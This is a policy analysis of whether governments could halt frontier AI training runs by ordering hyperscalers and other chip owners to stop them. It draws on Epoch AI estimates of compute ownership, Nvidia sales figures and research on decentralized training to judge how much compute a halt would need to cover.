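# Could governments halt frontier AI training through the few companies that own most AI chips?

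## What would it mean to enforce a halt through the owners of AI chips?

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through computing capacity, or "compute". The most capable AI models are trained with enormous calculations on specialised chips, which are housed in large data centres owned by identifiable companies. A government that wanted to stop the development of such models could therefore order these companies to stop the largest training jobs, without regulating researchers, software or data. This would go much further than earlier measures: governments already subsidise compute and restrict exports of it, and they have required companies to report large uses of it.

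### Training runs and the chips behind them

A training run is the sustained computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. The developer feeds data through a network of adjustable numbers (the weights), measures how far the output is from the target, changes the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Running the finished model, for customers or in the developer's own research, is called inference.

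Training with more compute predictably produces better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes this relationship in terms of "scaling laws", under which performance on the training objective improves smoothly as model size, data and compute grow. Frontier developers, the companies working at or near the limit of current capability, have therefore used more compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it had estimated by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5×10²⁶ operations.

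Training a frontier model on a few machines would take far too long. The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100, which is about 2×10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. Real runs take longer because they fall well short of peak speed.

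Developers can't make up for a lack of chips by training for longer, either. Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later, with better chips and methods, can still finish first. Frontier runs were on course to reach that limit around 2027, after which growth has to come from more hardware. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips at a Texas site for GPT-6 Astra, its largest run up to that point, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

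The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers want them close together on a very fast network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) even said that large-scale training requires chips in one physical place. That claim described the technology of the time. Epoch AI now lists spreading a run over several clusters as one way for developers to keep growing.

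### From the chip maker to the developer

Several companies help produce and operate the AI chips used to train models. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs the largest share of these chips. The finished chips go into data centers, where compute providers make them available to those who develop or run AI models.

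Compute providers include the hyperscalers (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which are among the largest owners of data centers and hold most of the world's AI compute. They also include neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Heim and colleagues also count a company that supplies only itself as a compute provider, as Meta largely did at the time, because a technology firm could otherwise escape regulation by calling its usage internal.

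Developers have quite different relationships with these providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' chips. A developer can also own or directly lease chips and run them itself, without going through a cloud company. A site where it does this is called a developer-controlled data center.

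An enforcement point is any place in this chain where a government can give an order and make a company obey it. ASML and the developer are both candidates. Under this proposal, governments would act through the company between them, which owns the chips and lets others use them.

### Owning, operating, using and having jurisdiction

"Control" of a cluster can mean owning the chips, operating them, using them, or having legal jurisdiction over them. Discussions of AI compute often conflate these meanings, but the differences matter a great deal for a halt.

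OpenAI's first Stargate site, a cluster at Abilene, Texas, for example, is on land owned by Lancium (DatacenterDynamics, *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*). Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, funds the eight buildings through a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure (Crusoe, 2025), and also runs the facility. Oracle leases it for fifteen years and supplies the hardware, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Stargate secures 11.6 billion dollars for mega data center*. Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud platform by September 2025.

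OpenAI is the customer at the Stargate site in Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and puts the cluster at about 1.02 million H100 equivalents drawing 824 megawatts in November 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*.

Several of these companies could stop a training run at Abilene. OpenAI could end the job itself, and Oracle could cut off OpenAI's access to the machines. Crusoe could presumably shut off the power or cooling, but that would also take down everything else in the building. Lancium and Blue Owl own valuable assets but have no obvious way to stop a run. An order addressed to "the owner of the data center" might therefore reach a company that can't stop only the targeted run, so it would be more useful to address the order to Oracle.

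The law is simple in this case because the site is in Texas and the main companies are American, but it gets more complicated abroad. International law lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its nationals elsewhere. If Oracle ran the same cluster in Norway, Norway would have the territorial claim and the United States would still have a claim on Oracle. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, describes operators as jurisdictional "hooks" into foreign sites for this reason. It adds that a government claiming jurisdiction over a data center does not necessarily gain control of it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which depends on jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which depends on who can see what the machines are doing and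 has the authority to direct them.

Epoch AI assigns chip ownership without strict legal or financial criteria, and credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. Its ownership figures do not include the chips' locations. The share of compute owned by US companies is therefore not a measure of how much compute is in the US or how much US developers use. Chips can also be rented through more than one company. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, so the owner of the chips may not know who is using them.

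### What a halt covers

Proposals for a halt differ widely in scope. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, potentially lasting decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a narrower "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent frontier training runs above agreed thresholds. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish the capacities a government might want: restricting training, inference, and post-training (further work that improves a model after its main training run).

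In this report, a halt is a government order to stop training above a stated size until the government lifts the order. A stoppage of a few days achieves little, because developers routinely save the state of a run and can resume it where it left off. The order covers post-training above that size. Smaller experiments and inference may continue.

This leaves most of a developer's computing untouched. Epoch AI's figures suggest that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If 2025 followed the same pattern, final runs took less than a quarter of the total. Training and inference can also share a site. OpenAI said in *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* that it was running early training and inference workloads at Abilene.

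A halt could cover every AI chip or only large training runs. Switching off every chip requires no judgement about what the chips are doing, but it would cut off about a billion users of OpenAI's products alone. Halting only large training runs would spare those users but be harder to enforce, because somebody would have to tell forbidden workloads from permitted ones on the same kind of machine.

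It also leaves some risks in place. Barnett and colleagues note that if dangerous systems already exist, restrictions on training come too late and governments would have to control inference. Training and inference are also hard to separate, because developers can use existing models to help train new ones. OpenAI said that other models played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra. A size limit also misses small specialised systems. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which reached superhuman performance at predicting protein structures with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

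Setting the size threshold is a separate difficulty, because any threshold becomes outdated. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that figure in early 2024, but Grok 4 later used about five times as much. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size in a month.

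### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues give four properties that make compute easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI.

**Large clusters of AI chips are detectable.** Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and the Abilene data center now draws over thirty times as much. Epoch AI tracked construction there building by building, using satellite and drone images, regulatory filings and company statements. But Sastry and colleagues caution that a determined builder could hide a site underground or inside another industrial facility, and that finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are computing. They also expect detection to become harder if developers learn to train across many scattered sites.

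**Access to AI chips can be denied.** A chip can do only one customer's work at a time, and whoever possesses it controls its network connection and power supply. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that monitoring or restricting AI work in data centers faced no technological hurdles.

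**Compute can be measured.** An inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed, which is how the H100e figures above were calculated. No comparable method exists for measuring a research team's talent.

**The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated.** ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. This property bears on a halt less directly than the others, because control over ASML or TSMC affects only future chips, while a halt has to reach chips already installed and running. Reaching those depends on concentration further down the chain, among the companies that own the data centers.

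Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and rate data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast with data and algorithms is hard to dispute. The weakness is that only whoever possesses a chip can directly exclude others from using it, and in frontier training that is almost never a government. A government has to work through the company that possesses the chips, so enforcement depends on law and corporate behaviour as well as on the chips' physical properties.

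### The argument

Put as premises, the case that governments could halt frontier training through the owners of AI chips runs as follows:

1. Frontier training needs large amounts of compute, and few firms hold that much.
2. Those firms can detect a training run above the stated size and stop it.
3. Governments can compel them to do so.
4. The firms will comply.
5. Too little compute lies elsewhere to matter. Put in terms of coverage, meaning the share of the world's compute whose operators are bound by the halt and able to carry it out, the residual compute outside that coverage is too small to sustain frontier training.

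If all five hold, governments already have a working way to halt frontier training. The sections that follow test each premise in turn.

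## How concentrated is AI compute?

The argument's first premise is that few firms hold enough compute for frontier training. Ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The 71% figure is about a year old because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026, for which it had not finalised the data.

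According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, to about 20 million H100e. If it has kept growing at close to that pace, most of today's compute is newer than the ownership estimate. More recent evidence about ownership has to come from chip sales, which in 2026 have gone to a wider range of buyers.

### Who owns the chips

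Google owns the most AI compute, about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100e. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025. By subtraction, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together had about 7 million.

The next largest owners have far less compute than these five. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has about 850,000 H100e and that xAI, now part of SpaceX, has about 550,000. Together with the five hyperscalers, they have about 78% of the world's AI compute. All seven companies are American, so the US government would need to send only seven orders to reach most of the world's AI compute.

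It is much less clear who owns the remaining 4 million or so H100e. Epoch AI has no full breakdown, but thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group, and there are at least dozens of neoclouds. Governments back sovereign AI projects so that their countries depend less on foreign compute. These projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, though private companies own many of them. Chinese companies have officially bought about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips since 2022, and they also buy nearly all of Huawei's chips. Some owners have little to do with language models. Tesla, whose main AI product is self-driving software, reported 120,000 H100e of training compute in September 2025.

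### How reliable the ownership estimates are

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses the chip makers' revenue and estimated prices to work out how many chips they sold, then estimates how many went to each buyer.

Epoch AI assigns all of Google's and Amazon's own chips to the company that designed them, because neither company appears to have sold any to outsiders before 2026. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, but it doesn't say how much each of them spends. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates and then compares the result with each company's capital spending.

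Analysts' figures implied that Meta made up about 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised the estimate to about 13% for 2025, because an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia hardware was a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending. It found that implausible in a year when Meta was rapidly building AI data centers. Epoch AI also allows for the 5% to 10% discount that hyperscalers get on Nvidia servers, which gives them 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than they would get at the average price.

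By this method, the five hyperscalers own about 60% of all Nvidia compute. Their share of all AI compute is higher, at 71%, mainly because Google and Amazon also own all their in-house chips.

The estimate for CoreWeave is firmer because the company publishes more data. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI calculated the number of new chips from the added power. It then calculated that a fleet of that size should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

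All of these estimates share some limits:

- **The unit is peak speed.** An H100e takes no account of a chip's memory, its software or how fast it moves data. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e because of its rated speed, whatever a developer gets out of it in practice. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which usually depends more on calculating speed than inference does. That makes it a reasonable unit for judging a halt on training.
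- **Sold chips are not yet running chips.** Chip makers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. Installation can take weeks or months more. With a delay of one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. With a delay of two quarters, only about 12 million were.
- **Smuggled chips have no known owner.** Epoch AI leaves them out of its main figures for China and estimates separately that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia sold these chips to somebody, so the world total should already include them. Epoch AI assumes that most went through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. If so, smuggling leaves the hyperscalers' 71% unchanged, but as much as 8% of the world's compute could be in Chinese hands without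 appearing in official sales to China.

The weakest input is probably the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's 2025 sales, because the analysts' estimates behind it end in January 2025. But if the hyperscalers owned 55% of Nvidia compute instead of 60%, their share of all AI compute would fall by less than five points, since Nvidia's chips are only part of the total. The exact figure of 71% is uncertain, but it is hard to see how the five companies could own less than half.

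### Owners and users

Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute five frontier developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The table lists these estimates alongside the main chip owners.

| Developer | Compute used, median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of 16 million running | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
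| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | SpaceX |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 31% of the 20 million sold or 38% of the 16 million running. If installation takes two quarters and only 12 million were running, the five developers used about half of those.

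The quality of the evidence varies by developer. OpenAI published the power capacity of the data centers it uses (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), which converts fairly directly into a number of chips. Anthropic published nothing comparable, and the estimate for it is based partly on an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies don't say how they divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with older uses such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements.

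The table omits some compute that runs frontier models. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on machines that OpenAI doesn't operate. Epoch AI thinks counting such machines would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and Anthropic's by a similar proportion. But all of this compute is used for inference, which a halt on training wouldn't affect.

At the end of 2025, most AI compute was probably used for things other than frontier AI. It ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. A halt covering every hyperscaler chip would mostly affect companies that don't train frontier models.

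But the hyperscalers owned more than 71% of the compute that frontier developers used. Of the five developers in the table, only SpaceXAI owned most of what it used, and it accounted for a tenth of the 6.1 million H100e. The hyperscalers may therefore have owned up to 90% of the five developers' total, minus whatever OpenAI and others rented from CoreWeave and other neoclouds. This share matters more to the first premise than the hyperscalers' share of all the world's chips.

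That proportion has probably fallen since. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. It also ordered $21 billion of TPUs to own directly. Epoch AI expected these to make up 10% to 20% of all TPUs produced in 2026.

Compute use is also becoming more concentrated among developers. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster still. The two companies used somewhere between 15% and 20% of running compute at the end of that year. In an example from Epoch AI, if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to continue indefinitely, because once two companies have most of the world's chips, they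 can't keep growing faster than the supply.

### Nvidia's sales in 2026

There are no ownership estimates for 2026, but Nvidia has reported its sales. Its data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of this and everyone else for $47.5 billion, according to the published commentary of Nvidia's chief financial officer, cited in Tunguz's *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026). secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, gives the same two figures.

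Hyperscalers therefore accounted for 56% of these sales. According to Tunguz, sales to hyperscalers grew 71% over the year and sales to the others grew 195%, which implies that the hyperscalers' share was 69% a year earlier. The year-earlier quarter was unusual, so the apparent steep fall may be misleading. S&P Global (2026) reports the same breakdown for the quarter that ended in July 2026. The July 2025 figures can be calculated from the growth rates in that report, and the April 2026 figures from growth rates that Tunguz quotes.

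| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers ($ billion) | Other buyers ($ billion) | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (calculated) | 24 | 17 | 59% |
| October 2025 (calculated) | 35 | 16 | 69% |
| April 2026 (calculated) | 43 | 32 | 57% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 55% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% |

The hyperscalers' share has fallen by only a few percentage points since July 2025 and has barely moved since April 2026. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that buyers other than the hyperscalers would make up "roughly half" of its data-center business (Fortune, 2026). But by November, Nvidia was becoming more selective about helping neoclouds with financing, which Tunguz thinks could slow the smaller ones.

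The April figure in the table differs from the one Nvidia first published. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, Kress reported $38 billion from hyperscalers and $37 billion from others. The growth rates Nvidia gave in August imply April figures of about $43 billion and $32 billion, so Nvidia seems to have reclassified some customers as hyperscalers. Comparing the May announcement with the November one would therefore wrongly suggest that hyperscalers' share of revenue has been growing.

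These sales are also an imperfect measure of who controls compute. Nvidia (2026) defines its hyperscale group as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, which may not match Epoch AI's five. Its other group, "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise", includes neoclouds and sovereign projects, but also manufacturers, laboratories and ordinary businesses that run AI on their own premises. Tunguz loosely calls this whole group neoclouds, which makes the shift look more relevant to frontier training than it is. A thousand companies with a few hundred chips each could add a lot to Nvidia's revenue even if none of them could train a frontier model.

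Like Microsoft, Meta also rents some of the neoclouds' chips. Neither column includes the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, so Nvidia's sales understate the hyperscalers' share of new compute.

### Whether the hyperscalers' share is falling

A lower share of new sales takes time to show up in the total stock. If the stock grows by a factor of g over some period, and hyperscalers get a share a of the additions, then:

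new share = (old share + (g − 1) × a) ÷ g

If hyperscalers start with 71% of AI chips and take 60% of the additions as the stock triples, their share would fall to about 64%. For every 100 chips at the start, they would own the original 71 plus 120 of the 200 added, or 191 of 300. If the stock only doubled, their share would be about 66%. If it tripled a second time on the same terms, their share would fall to 61%. As long as they took 60% of the additions, their share would approach 60% but never fall below it.

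The 60% figure is an assumption, and its accuracy depends mostly on Google's and Amazon's in-house chips. Hyperscalers account for 56% of Nvidia's sales by value, or about 58% by number of chips because they get a discount. Assuming they also get 58% of all other chips except the in-house ones, their share of compute would stay at 71% only if in-house chips made up nearly a third of all new compute.

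Google's chips alone probably won't be enough. Some analysts expected production of more than 4 million TPUs in 2026. If there were 4 million and all were TPUv7s, they would come to about 9 million H100e, of which Anthropic would own over 1 million. The remainder, Google's part, would be about a fifth of the 40 million H100e that a tripling of the world's stock would add. Amazon would have to add more than 4 million H100e of its own chips to make up the difference. Its Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's compute, had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

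A rough calculation from these numbers, without Amazon's chips, gives hyperscalers about 64% of the additions and about two-thirds of the stock after it triples. Including Amazon's chips would raise these shares, and including Huawei's, which go almost entirely to Chinese companies, would lower them.

The evidence suggests that ownership became more concentrated until the end of 2025 and has probably become slightly less concentrated in 2026. The hyperscalers' share rose from 63% to 71%, so they must have acquired more than 71% of the compute added in that period. Given the 2026 sales, they are unlikely to still be acquiring that large a share. If this decline in concentration continues for another year or two, five companies would still own well over half of the world's AI compute.

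The amount of compute outside the hyperscalers is growing much faster than their share is shrinking. At the end of 2025 it was about 5.8 million H100e, more than three times what OpenAI was using. If the world's stock triples, compute outside the hyperscalers will reach about 17 million H100e even if they keep their 71% share, and about 22 million if their share falls to 64%.

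## How much compute must be covered for a halt to hold?

Orders to the five hyperscalers would not cover those 5.8 million H100e, or 29% of the world's AI compute. Even though the hyperscalers own most of the compute, a halt would hold only if no one could use the rest for a training run above the limit.

### The size of a frontier run

The size of a training run is the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that speed the run achieves in practice (its utilisation), times its length in seconds. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, an H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 16 bits, 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for 100 days would perform:

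100,000 × 0.99×10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 3.4×10²⁶ operations

That cluster would have been 0.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The same formula gives the number of H100s other runs would need to finish in 100 days.

| Size of run (operations) | What it corresponds to | H100s needed | Share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | Threshold in the EU AI Act | 2,900 | 0.015% |
| 10²⁶ | Threshold in the revoked US order | 29,000 | 0.15% |
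| 3.4×10²⁶ | The example above | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 5×10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 146,000 | 0.7% |
| 5×10²⁷ | Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 to late 2026 | 1,460,000 | 7% |

The EU AI Act presumes that models above its threshold have "high impact capabilities" and gives their developers extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The 100,000-chip cluster would pass that threshold in three days and the American threshold in a month. Neither threshold was meant as a ban. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10²⁶ operations was Grok 3, in February 2025, and there should be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

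The size of the largest runs today is uncertain. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest would now be around 5×10²⁷ operations. The hardware behind GPT-6 Astra suggests a lower figure. If OpenAI used 100,000 of the Blackwell chips installed at Abilene, each worth about 2.5 H100s, a 100-day run would come to about 9×10²⁶ operations. Growth is also uneven. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's focus on post-training methods that it wasn't yet ready to use at the larger scale. A reasonable guess for late 2026 seems to be 10²⁷ to 5×10²⁷ operations.

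Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the chip counts in the table, and a nine-month run, about the longest that makes sense, would cut them by almost two-thirds.

These figures exclude the experiments that precede a final training run. A halt would permit the smaller experiments, so the final run is the right comparison for the residual compute.

### Why the residual is less usable than it looks

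Some of the 5.8 million H100e were not yet running at the end of 2025. If these chips took as long to install as everyone else's, between 3.5 million and 4.6 million of them were running.

They also had many owners, most of them much smaller than CoreWeave. A developer that wanted a very large amount of compute from the smaller owners would need agreements with several of them, and more people would know about the project with each agreement.

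Most of these chips are already in use. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that supply was tight and that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. Owners could still free them for training, because contracts with customers expire and an owner can buy its way out of them. A halt would also make uncovered chips more valuable to anyone still willing to train on them.

Location is a stronger obstacle. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in the same training run normally update one another several times a second. Ten thousand chips in each of ten cities are therefore much less useful for training than 100,000 in one building.

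These obstacles greatly shrink the usable residual, but a forbidden run needs only a small part of it. The 100,000-chip cluster is 1.7% of the residual's 5.8 million H100e. If 95% of the residual were unusable, the remaining 290,000 H100e could still support two runs the size of Grok 4's at once. To leave fewer than 100,000 H100e uncovered, a halt would need to cover more than 99.5% of the world's AI compute, and that percentage rises as the world's stock grows. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments might track a large share of all chips and still miss enough for a large, unmonitored run.

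### The largest uncovered cluster

No halt is likely to cover 99.5% of compute. A halt could still work with less coverage, because its success depends mostly on how much of the uncovered compute a single developer can use for one training run.

A halt that covers less of the world's compute can be much harder to defeat if the uncovered chips are spread across many unconnected sites. Suppose a halt covers 95% of the world's compute and the other 5% is a single site with a million H100e. That site could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about two weeks. If a halt instead covers 71% and the rest is spread evenly over a thousand unconnected sites, almost six times as much compute is uncovered, but each site has only 5,800 H100e. In 100 days, each site could perform about 2×10²⁵ operations, a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total.

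The actual distribution is less favourable than this second case. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* names SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data center in November 2026. SpaceX is not one of the five hyperscalers, so orders to those five, which own 71% of the world's compute, would not cover Colossus 2. Epoch AI projected that the site would have about 1.1 million H100e from July, enough for a run of almost 4×10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

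A simple remedy in this case would be a sixth order, to SpaceX. The largest remaining site with a listed owner outside the five hyperscalers was due to have about 270,000 H100e by the end of October 2026. The sixth order would therefore make the largest known uncovered site three-quarters smaller, while adding only a few percentage points to coverage.

That comparison has gaps because nobody has a complete list of sites. Epoch AI's data listed no owner for two even larger projects, one in Malaysia due to reach about 490,000 H100e in October and one in Iowa due to reach about 990,000 in November. By September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. It concentrates on the largest sites, so it probably hasn't missed many of them, but it also prioritizes the United States and could have missed a large facility elsewhere.

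A site's capacity can also overstate or understate the compute available for a single training run. The owner may divide a large data center among several customers, none of whom can use all of it. The owner may also connect several campuses into one cluster, which Epoch AI describes as uncommon and so far demonstrated only below the frontier. The revoked US order partly addressed this by defining a cluster by its speed and internal network as well as its location. Providers had to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision.

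### Training across distant sites

If developers could train as well on scattered chips as on a single cluster, the total compute left outside a halt would matter as much as the largest cluster left outside it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. Large companies could link their own data centers, or many participants could pool their chips over the internet. Both rely on methods that let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less information, but they would affect a halt quite differently.

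Large companies are interested in linking sites mainly for electricity and reliability. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives an example of a 10-gigawatt training run shared by a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. It predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a way to keep training running when chips fail. In standard training, one failed chip can stall all the others. The team divided the chips into groups that kept training when another group failed, and the resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones on text and image tasks. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, dividing them into 16 groups kept the system doing useful work 86% of the time, compared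 with 40% for a single group. The real experiments used only thousands of chips, so they don't show that the method works for a frontier run.

Linking data centers wouldn't help hyperscalers evade a halt much, because an order to a company such as Google would apply to all of its sites, however they are connected. The risk comes from owners the halt doesn't cover, who might link several medium-sized sites for a training run that no single site could support. They would still need large facilities and fast connections between them, and both are fairly easy to find.

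Training over the ordinary internet would be harder to police, but it is far behind the frontier. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public training run by the company Pluralis. In 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters (weights) on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text). Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the system reached 63% of the efficiency of a centralised cluster of H100s.

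By a standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token, this run took about 2.6×10²² operations, roughly 20,000 times fewer than Grok 4's. A government could also still have ordered someone to stop it. No participant had the complete model, but one gatekeeper program admitted every machine, and Pluralis hosted the services that saved and monitored the run.

The largest model reported by March 2026 to have been trained over the internet has 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that it is competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size, including Meta's older LLaMA models, but notes that differences in training data and methods make the comparison imperfect. The model is a large advance over earlier internet-based runs, but LLaMA is far behind the current frontier.

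Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest decentralized training runs before Covenant-72B used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. The largest active network it found, which was then training Covenant-72B, would have needed almost 18 years to match the number of operations in Grok 4's training run. Spreading a run across separate groups of chips also wastes compute. In one set of experiments, going from one group to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. A naive extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a centralised one.

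But the compute used for internet-based training has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that internet-based training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to assemble enough chips. A network as large as Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2×10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of what was needed to train Grok 4. A network with as much funding as Bitcoin's could reach 3×10²⁷ operations.

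The forecast of five and a half years assumes that frontier developers keep training larger models, so it shouldn't be used to estimate how long a halt would last. If a halt kept the frontier where it is, internet-based runs growing twentyfold a year would close a 1,000-fold gap in a little over two years. Growth at that rate for that long is doubtful, and it would require much larger networks than exist today.

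### Doing more with less compute

Better methods also reduce the compute a developer needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this algorithmic progress as both the drop in compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability and the gain in capability from a fixed amount of compute. During a halt, the drop in compute would help developers on small uncovered clusters catch up, while the gain in capability would let developers who obey the order keep improving their permitted models.

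Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If governments banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a permitted run could match the capability of a model the size of Grok 4 after about 18 months at the low rate, or less than five months at the high rate. Governments could lower the limit in response, but then they would have to monitor smaller clusters, which more companies own.

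Algorithmic progress might slow under a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 (measured on a logarithmic scale) to the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes helped large runs more than small ones. Some of the apparent steady improvement in methods may therefore have come from the growth in compute, which a halt would stop. Developers limited to small clusters would also gain less than the historical average.

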